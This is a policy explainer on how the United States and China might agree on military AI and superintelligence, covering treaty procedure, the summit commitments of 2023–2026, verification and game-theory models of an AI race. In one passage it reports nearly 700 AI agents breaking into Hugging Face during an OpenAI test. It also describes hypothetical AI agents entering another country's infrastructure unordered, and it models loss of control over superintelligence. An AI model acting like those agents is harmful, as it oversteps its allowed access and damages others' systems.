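# A US-China agreement on military AI and superintelligence: obstacles, precedents and prerequisites

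## What kinds of agreement are being discussed?

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use those weapons. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a line for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements is a treaty, but some American politicians want one. The boldest proposal would have both countries renounce superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

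The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't commit either side to discussing superintelligence in the sense just given.

### Three objects of agreement

The narrowest kind of agreement covers AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders, releases or withholds nuclear weapons. The existing example is the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes its key phrase, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The phrase covers the decision itself but does not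 mention software that sorts radar data or ranks threats before a president hears of them, so a state could comply with the wording while AI shaped most of what its leader knew.

Military AI outside the nuclear chain is a far larger field. Lonergan's list of uses includes intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, autonomous manoeuvre and "back office" work. Most of the argument is about two kinds of system. A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Turkish outlet Anews explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely operated drone can look much the same from outside, but its operator makes all of those choices. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

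The example here is the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summarized it on television: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nobody has said how this would work in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

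Superintelligence is different because developers are still trying to build it. An agreement about it would restrict mostly civilian research and engineering before the feared product exists. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate a comprehensive treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He compared it with the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that seventeen Democratic senators made a milder request a few days later. They asked for common rules for testing advanced systems and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

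The Reagan comparison fits the nuclear and military cases better than it fits the ban on superintelligence that Sanders had in mind. The missiles belonged to the two governments that signed, and a rule about who may order a strike likewise concerns people and equipment under each government's command. A ban on superintelligence would apply to companies and would have to specify what they may not build.

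### From hotline to treaty

The lightest form of agreement is the confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline or advance notice that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting any capability. Lonergan counts the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel as measures of this kind. She does not call them arms control, because neither would slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and neither includes enforcement or verification. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November the channel was not yet operating and communication still ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

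A political commitment goes a step further. Governments state that they will or will not do something, which carries political weight but no legal obligation. The best-known case is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which 35 states signed. Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, that the accords included confidence-building measures, so the two forms can overlap in one document. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is a political commitment. The Shenzhen understanding is at most a political commitment, and VOA could not find it in any written statement issued after the meeting.

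American presidents claim the power to make such commitments alone, and Congress has long disputed how far that power goes. A law that took effect in September 2023 requires the executive branch to report important non-binding instruments to Congress. It exempts instruments made under the legal authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. A pledge on military AI could be exempt, depending on which department makes it.

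An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president does not submit it to the Senate for consent as a treaty. Mulligan cites commentators who estimate that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements take this form. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, some on an earlier treaty, and some on an ordinary act of Congress, which both houses must pass.

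The president has less freedom to make agreements on weapons. Section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code (reproduced in govinfo's *Policy formulation*) forbids any action under that chapter or any other act that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it goes through the treaty process or Congress passes further legislation. Congress has used the legislative route once for a major nuclear agreement, in 1972, when it authorised the SALT I Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union, a five-year interim limit on strategic offensive arms. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concludes that Congress can even authorise an executive agreement that substantially changes an existing arms control treaty. However, when the Senate consented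 to treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, it declared that it would consider significant arms limits only as treaties.

It is unclear whether these rules would cover superintelligence, because a cap on what a private company may train is not obviously a limit on "armaments". Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway to give the government power to impose such a cap.

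The most formal kind of agreement is a ratified treaty. International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a "treaty", but American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate. The executive branch negotiates and signs the treaty, the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds majority, and the president then ratifies it. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Seventeen senators, all from one party, are asking for a pact, far fewer than the 67 needed. The Senate may also attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify.

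China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs) governs how China enters into treaties. The State Council, China's cabinet, examines a signed treaty and passes it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. The Standing Committee decides on ratification, and the president ratifies accordingly. This procedure covers political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement that the parties decide to make subject to ratification. The statute's list does not name arms control. Lesser agreements need only be approved by the State Council or filed with it. Withdrawing from an agreement follows the same procedure as concluding it.

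In China, the Communist Party's leadership probably makes the real decision before a treaty reaches the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for ratification. Under regulations in force since January 2023, officials must bring treaties that touch vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). A pact on AI weapons or superintelligence would surely qualify. It is hard to imagine the Standing Committee rejecting a treaty that the Party leadership has approved, whereas an American president can sign one in good faith and then lose the Senate vote. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to question whether the US will ratify what its president signs, and American negotiators have reason to prefer a form of agreement that avoids the Senate, even though a later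 president could abandon it more easily.

### The vocabulary of arms control

An agreement can limit something to a certain number or size, as the 1972 Interim Agreement did for strategic offensive arms, or ban it entirely, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. Bans require the parties to give up more, but they are often easier to police because a single forbidden item proves a violation, while checking a limit requires counting.

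Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying with an agreement. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe its purpose as building confidence, since a country can commit itself more readily if it has grounds to think that others are complying. They also examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "AI must remain under human control" is a poor clause by that standard, because no inspector could say what would violate it. "No training run above a stated size" is better because it at least specifies a quantity.

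States gather part of the evidence through national technical means, meaning their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which they use to monitor a rival without entering its territory. Satellite images can show missile silos and probably very large data centres, but not what the software in a command post recommends to an officer.

Breakout means abandoning a limit, or secretly breaking it, fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A country that had paused AI development would still own its chips and could switch them back on. How much it gained would depend on how quickly the other side noticed and could restart its own work. Treaties usually try to make departure slow and visible through a withdrawal clause, which sets the grounds for leaving and the notice required, but such a clause does little about secret cheating.

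### The parts of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a developer buys or rents very large numbers of specialised chips and links them in a data centre, a building with the power and cooling to run them. During a training run, which can last for months, the chips process enormous quantities of text, code and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

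An agreement could cover any of these parts. Inspectors could count chips, monitor data centres or check that training runs stay within a compute cap. Weights are harder to monitor because someone can copy them without removing the original, and may leave no trace.

Washington already restricts some of these parts on its own, and its experience gives an idea of where a joint limit would leak. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to Bessent. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) lists several ways round the controls:

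- Smuggling. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty.
- Renting computing power in another country. A White House official accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Beijing has pushed back on the allegations.
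- Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy the behaviour of a larger one and so avoids much of the cost. Washington accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Beijing calls the charge unfounded.

These remain accusations, but a chip count would miss chips rented abroad, and a cap on training compute would not fully account for what a developer had gained by distillation.

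### Who would remain outside

Bessent calls the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". No other pair of countries could achieve as much by agreeing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If only one of them held back, the other would have a chance to gain ground.

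The United States and China could still not settle everything by themselves. Seven other states have nuclear weapons. Others supply parts of the AI industry or host its data centres. In November 2026 the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. Many governments also want a say. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, contrasts the bilateral channel with a call for control of frontier AI that 22 political leaders first signed in September. The leaders asked for mandatory testing, common standards and perhaps a UN body to verify compliance, but neither the United States nor China signed the call.

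How much an agreement needs other countries to join depends on what it covers. A pledge between two nuclear powers about their own launch decisions is useful even if nobody else joins, but a ban on superintelligence is worth much less if a laboratory can train the banned model in a third country.

The other gap is private developers, which build most frontier models. Agreements between governments bind these companies only when each government makes them binding at home. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an OpenAI test. No government had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before an incident channel could work, both governments would have to require major AI companies at home to report serious incidents to them. Only then could the governments agree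 on which incidents to pass on.

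## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

In three years of summits, the United States and China have agreed to one written restriction on what they may do with AI, a sentence from November 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their other written commitments on AI are to hold talks or set up a communication line. The evidence for a wider promise about military AI, from November 2026, is a statement by an American official on television.

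### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House account, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. China's account also lists a government dialogue on AI among the results. Neither government announced the pledge that the *South China Morning Post* had predicted, which was to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads.

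The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden. The two countries cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI that year, but both resolutions left out military uses.

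Biden and Xi held their last meeting while Biden was president on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House added that they had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear pledge in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China did so in Lima, but Russia still has not.

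The Lima sentence set no deadline, created no working group and gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance. It also required little change, since neither government had proposed to let software decide on a nuclear strike. But each government published the promise in its own name and in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it. Biden left office two months later, before officials had worked out anything more detailed.

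### AI moves into the trade talks

Trump and Xi met once in 2025, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and mainly discussed tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl. China's account of the meeting listed AI, telecoms fraud and infectious diseases among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, without giving further detail on AI.

When the two presidents met again in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to create a Board of Trade, which began operating in late September, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). They may also have discussed AI in Beijing, but formal talks on it did not take place until the autumn. On 20 September China's vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, has AI in its headline,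 but only its last sentence is about AI and the rest is about trade.

Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). That description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. He may have meant only the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", the series of trade negotiations he said it belonged to. The New York talks were the eighth round of that series.

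Diplomats and security officials held the Geneva talks, whereas He and Bessent are economic policymakers who spend most of their time together on tariffs. They have direct access to their presidents and meet often enough to keep a discussion going, which the Geneva delegations never did. But neither has authority over his country's military. An agreement on AI in military decisions would eventually need the involvement of the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army, which have no obvious role in the trade talks. AI may also become something to bargain with, since the same negotiators are handling tariffs.

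### Washington, September 2026: two versions of one outcome

Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September for a three-day visit. He called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Each government then published its own account of the results. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Berkowitz quotes the fact sheet's terms on AI, and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's.

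| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
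| Name of the technology | Reports that both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Keeps to "AI" |

The two versions match closely except in their vocabulary, which has already caused confusion. When Bessent spoke in November of a new dialogue "on SI", the Russian state outlet Sputnik added "superintelligence" in brackets in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Its readers could easily conclude that Washington and Beijing had opened talks on superintelligence, which they have not. It is also unclear whether China has adopted the American term. Trump said on 20 November that Xi liked it, but China's account of their meeting the day before still has Xi referring to artificial intelligence.

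An example that AFP takes from the researcher Christopher LaRoche shows the purpose of the incident channel. In it, AI agents from one country get into sensitive infrastructure in the other without anyone having ordered it, and the first country's government needs a way to convince the other that it is not attacking. The September terms leave open when to use the channel. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In written comments to AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end.

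The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS lists this separately from the AI channel, so an accident involving an AI-controlled drone could be handled through either or neither.

### The November round

Both governments left the details for the next meeting. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side explained that time had been very short in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post names three directions for November:

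- Common grades of risk, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- Rules for reporting incidents: which ones, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report.
- A place for AI in the wider exchanges between the two countries, with more countries having a say.

Bessent described a softer agenda in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-governmental group. Sputnik quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange would not oblige either country to do anything. A reporting rule with consequences for failing to report would be the first AI commitment between the two countries whose violation could be detected. Yuyuan Tantian is not the Chinese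 government, and its post may reflect what people near the talks hoped for more than what Beijing was ready to sign. Still, a few weeks before the meeting, the two lists overlapped very little.

It is unclear whether the round took place. A Taiwanese newspaper, the *United Daily News*, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, that He and Bessent had jointly chaired the September talks, and that officials were preparing the new round within the trade mechanism. The newspaper is the only source for the date, and some of its other details are slightly inaccurate. For example, it reported that the two sides had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, but both governments had named November. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, also treated the dialogue as still to come and proposed that it address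 what developers must do before they release a system.

Trade talks, at least, were on schedule. A Board of Trade working group discussed farm products in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day.

There is also no sign that the incident channel has opened. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report on the Shenzhen meeting, said the two sides were still expected to settle the details in the following days.

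### Shenzhen, November 2026: three accounts of one conversation

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

China's account appears in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua. Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's own proposal, and it does not mention weapons or armed forces. The article reports Trump's words when they were useful to Beijing, notably that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, but it includes no reply from him on AI.

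Trump's version is vaguer. According to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report of his NBC interview after the meeting, he said that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. At the White House on 20 November he said, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. As reported, neither remark concerned the armed forces.

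According to VOA, Trump had also told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This need not contradict his promise of guardrails, because a deal between two presidents may not count as globalist. But his refusal to accept anything that would "control or stifle" AI leaves little room for guardrails that would have much effect.

Only Bessent mentioned military decisions. Speaking to CNBC on the same day as Trump's press conference, he described the agreement in several ways that imply different rules. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions". He then spoke of the launch of a "major military operation". A rule about "any" military decision would require human involvement even when a ship's defences have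 only seconds to pick which incoming missile to shoot down. A rule about launching major operations would not cover that decision, and probably would not cover most individual drone strikes either. Udinmwen likewise notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, so he has good reason to know what the presidents discussed. But he also had an incentive to promote the trip. He presented the agreement as one of its major achievements, and KJZZ found few other tangible results. Xi's call for human control is broad enough to include a military rule, so Beijing could accept Bessent's account without changing its own. Trump's remark about definitions is harder to reconcile with Bessent's account. Most likely, the presidents agreed on human control in general terms, and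 Bessent added the military wording himself when asked about it on television. But they may have had a more specific exchange that neither Trump nor Xinhua thought worth reporting.

A written American account would help settle this, but the White House does not appear to have issued a fact sheet on the meeting like the one it issued in September. VOA did not find the promise in any written statement either, so an officer in either country who wanted to follow the Shenzhen understanding would have no text to consult. Lima remains the firmer commitment by this measure, although it covers much less of what armed forces do.

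### The declaration with Russia

The White House did publish one document from Shenzhen that day, the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Trump and Xi had also met with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had met together. All three governments released the resulting declaration. Ozimek (2026) found in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the versions differ mainly in the order of the leaders and countries.

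In the Chinese version, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". The declaration doesn't define strategic stability, which in nuclear policy usually means that no power has reason to strike first. Xi had used the phrase more loosely in his meeting with Trump, when he spoke of a "relationship of strategic stability" between China and the United States, which Chinese commentators extend to trade and Taiwan.

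Three of its four points concern UN reform, the supply of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The last reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Ozimek traces the sentence to a 1984 speech by Reagan and to Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement in Geneva the next year. The three countries had already repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

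The declaration does not mention AI. That is a pity, because it would have been the natural place to bring Russia into the Lima pledge. The United States and China had already accepted the wording, and Russia would only have had to agree to add one sentence about human control over the use of nuclear weapons to a paragraph about nuclear war.

The new dialogue could still take this up, but the declaration gives no date for it, and the governments want different things from it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, New START, expired in February 2026, and Ozimek reports that US officials want China in its replacement. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Chinese observers reply that their country's arsenal is still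 far smaller than the American and Russian ones, so three-way negotiations are neither fair nor realistic at this stage. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use avoids this dispute because it does not depend on how many warheads each country has.

The table lists the main commitments described above, including those that are only promises to meet.

| Date | Commitment | Written or oral | Legally binding? | Verification |
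|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI risks (held once, in Geneva in May 2024) | Written, in separate accounts | No | None needed; each side sees whether the other turns up |
| 16 November 2024 | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in separate accounts | No | None |
| 24–26 September 2026 | Hold a dialogue on AI, with the next meeting in November | Written, in separate accounts | No | None needed, as in 2023 |
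| 24–26 September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Written, in separate accounts | No | None; no public definition of an incident |
| 19 November 2026 | Involve humans in military decisions that use AI | Oral, according to Bessent | No | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Set up "joint guardrails" on AI | Oral, according to Trump | No | None; content undecided |
| 19 November 2026 | With Russia: never fight a nuclear war, and hold a dialogue on nuclear risks (no mention of AI) | Written, in a joint declaration | No | None |

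## When does it pay two rivals to limit a technology both want?

Two rivals can gain from limiting a technology when each would rather both hold back than both build it. Arms races often meet this condition, because both sides pay for them and may end up no stronger relative to each other. But each side may do better still if it is the only one to build, and then an unenforced promise is worth little. How much policing an agreement needs depends on what the rivals expect to gain and lose.

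### A model with four numbers

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Two governments each choose whether to restrain a technology or race for it. If both restrain it, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 1.

A side that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Since racing is better in either case, both sides race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about limits on autonomous weapons. A defence minister can keep rough military parity if both sides honour a verified limit, but would gain a decisive advantage in the air by ignoring the limit while the rival complied.

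Now suppose the two sign an agreement, and each has a probability p of detecting the other's cheating. Detection sends both back to racing, which is worth 1, while undetected cheating is worth 4. Cheating is therefore worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4, or 4 − 3p, on average. Compliance is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when p is at least one third.

The required one-in-three chance of detection depends heavily on how much racing alone is worth. If it were worth 10, the necessary chance would rise to about 78 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the victim finds out in time to catch up, before a breakout has succeeded.

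The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons probably doesn't pose the dilemma. Neither government appears to want what the pledge rules out, so breaking it alone would be worth less than 3, and each side can keep it without policing.

### When racing could end in catastrophe

With superintelligence, the developer could also lose control of what it has built, and everyone would suffer. If racing ends this way with probability r, and the catastrophe is scored at −10 for both governments, racing alone is worth (1 − r) × 4 + r × (−10), or 4 − 14r. That falls below 3 once r exceeds one fourteenth, or about 7 per cent. Mutual racing is worth 1 − 11r. Being left behind is worth −10r, because the catastrophe also reaches the government that held back.

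| Outcome for one government | No risk | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

With r at 10 per cent, a government does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Neither government gains by cheating a rival that is sure to hold back, so they need assurance more than policing. They may need a lot of assurance, because at this level of r a government does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 69 per cent likely to do the same. With r at 20 per cent, that threshold falls to 31 per cent.

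Suppose one government puts r at 5 per cent and the other at 10. The less worried government is still in a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone is worth 3.3 to it, and it will race whatever its rival does. The more worried one would restrain itself if its rival did, but it expects its rival to race and so races too. Both would have preferred mutual restraint. Reassuring the less worried government that its rival will hold back won't solve this, because it races mainly to exploit that restraint. It has to expect some chance of being caught, though about 11 per cent is now enough, since even undetected cheating carries some risk of catastrophe. Persuading it that the risk is higher could also work.

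Two governments could also agree on r but disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. If one scored it at −100, its threshold would drop from 7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The model assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which favours racing. If two racers run twice the risk of one, a government does better to hold back when the risk is above about 8 per cent, even if its rival races. Racing could also bring risks other than loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

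The model also leaves out a good deal:

- **Repeated play.** Governments that deal with each other year after year can punish a cheat later, which makes restraint easier to sustain. This helps with drones, which armed forces buy in batches. It helps much less if the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent lead.
- **Third parties and private firms.** Either may go on racing while both governments restrain, and mutual restraint is then worth less than 3.
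- **Uncertain leads.** The two governments are equals in the model. Real rivals are rarely level, and neither knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is.

### Leads and cut corners

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal study of such races to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that paper's model, developers choose how much care to take, and more care slows them down. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises as the race gets closer, instead of staying fixed like r, because a developer with a rival close behind has the most to gain from cutting corners. Additional competitors also raise the risk. Less obviously, good information about a rival's progress raises it too, because a developer that knows the race is close knows a little less care could win it.

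Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reduce the choice to racing or pausing. In their model a pause removes the risk of catastrophe, while racing carries a risk of 15 per cent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They score a safe win at 1 and write C for the cost of losing control. A state does best to match its rival's pause when

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × Q − 1

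W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). The racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe, s, is 0.85. Q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and σ is how much luck affects who wins.

If two states are equal (Q = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck matters little (σ = 0.1), both race when losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A companion formula shows that above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. Between those two thresholds the states face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the lower threshold halves to about 0.8, so a government that expects less from winning can accept a pause with less fear of losing control.

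If one state's lead is so large that it would win 95 times out of 100, under these formulas it pauses voluntarily, because it can do so with little risk of losing. The trailing state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. A negotiator who relied on this model would worry more about the trailing country than about the leader, and would worry about both if China is as close behind as Chris McGuire thinks.

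I would not rely on the paper's thresholds, because it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

More importantly, a moratorium in the model only delays the technology until it is safe, after which one of the two states still wins. The model therefore has little bearing on the permanent ban that some campaigners want.

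### Inspection that reveals too much

Inspections are the obvious way to raise the chance of detecting cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most deals fail over inspection. They point out that fear of cheating cannot explain these failures by itself, because a state could always prove its compliance by opening its territory. With perfect monitoring, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The other state would detect cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off.

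Inspections are difficult to agree on because they can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Monitoring has to show enough to reassure the inspecting state, but not so much that it would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. If the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both would gain from one.

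The most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid the programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom Washington was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

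Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Checking limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was. Inspections can also be designed to reveal less. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators gave up on "anytime, anywhere" inspections and settled for narrower checks, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

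Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The Iraqi recordings are better evidence because they show a government refusing inspection for the reason the theory gives.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much easier to distinguish from their civilian versions. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments can tolerate these inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little about tanks or submarines.

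Military AI is hard to limit on both counts. Software that picks out vehicles for a missile may differ from civilian image-recognition software only in its code and training data, so an inspector would need to examine both. The same software may also support intelligence, logistics and weapons, so inspecting it for one use could expose the others. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on certain kinds of attack without human approval, avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to count or classify software. But the other side may learn of a violation only after the attack.

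A limit on superintelligence could avoid part of the problem by covering civilian and military developers alike, because inspectors would then not have to work out what a large training run was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option that the interwar powers never took. A ban on all motor vehicles would have made it easy to rule out mechanised armies, but at an unreasonable cost to the civilian economy. Whether a limit on AI would be as costly depends on how much useful civilian work needs models above the limit. Inspectors would still be entering data centres that hold commercial secrets, and perhaps government ones.

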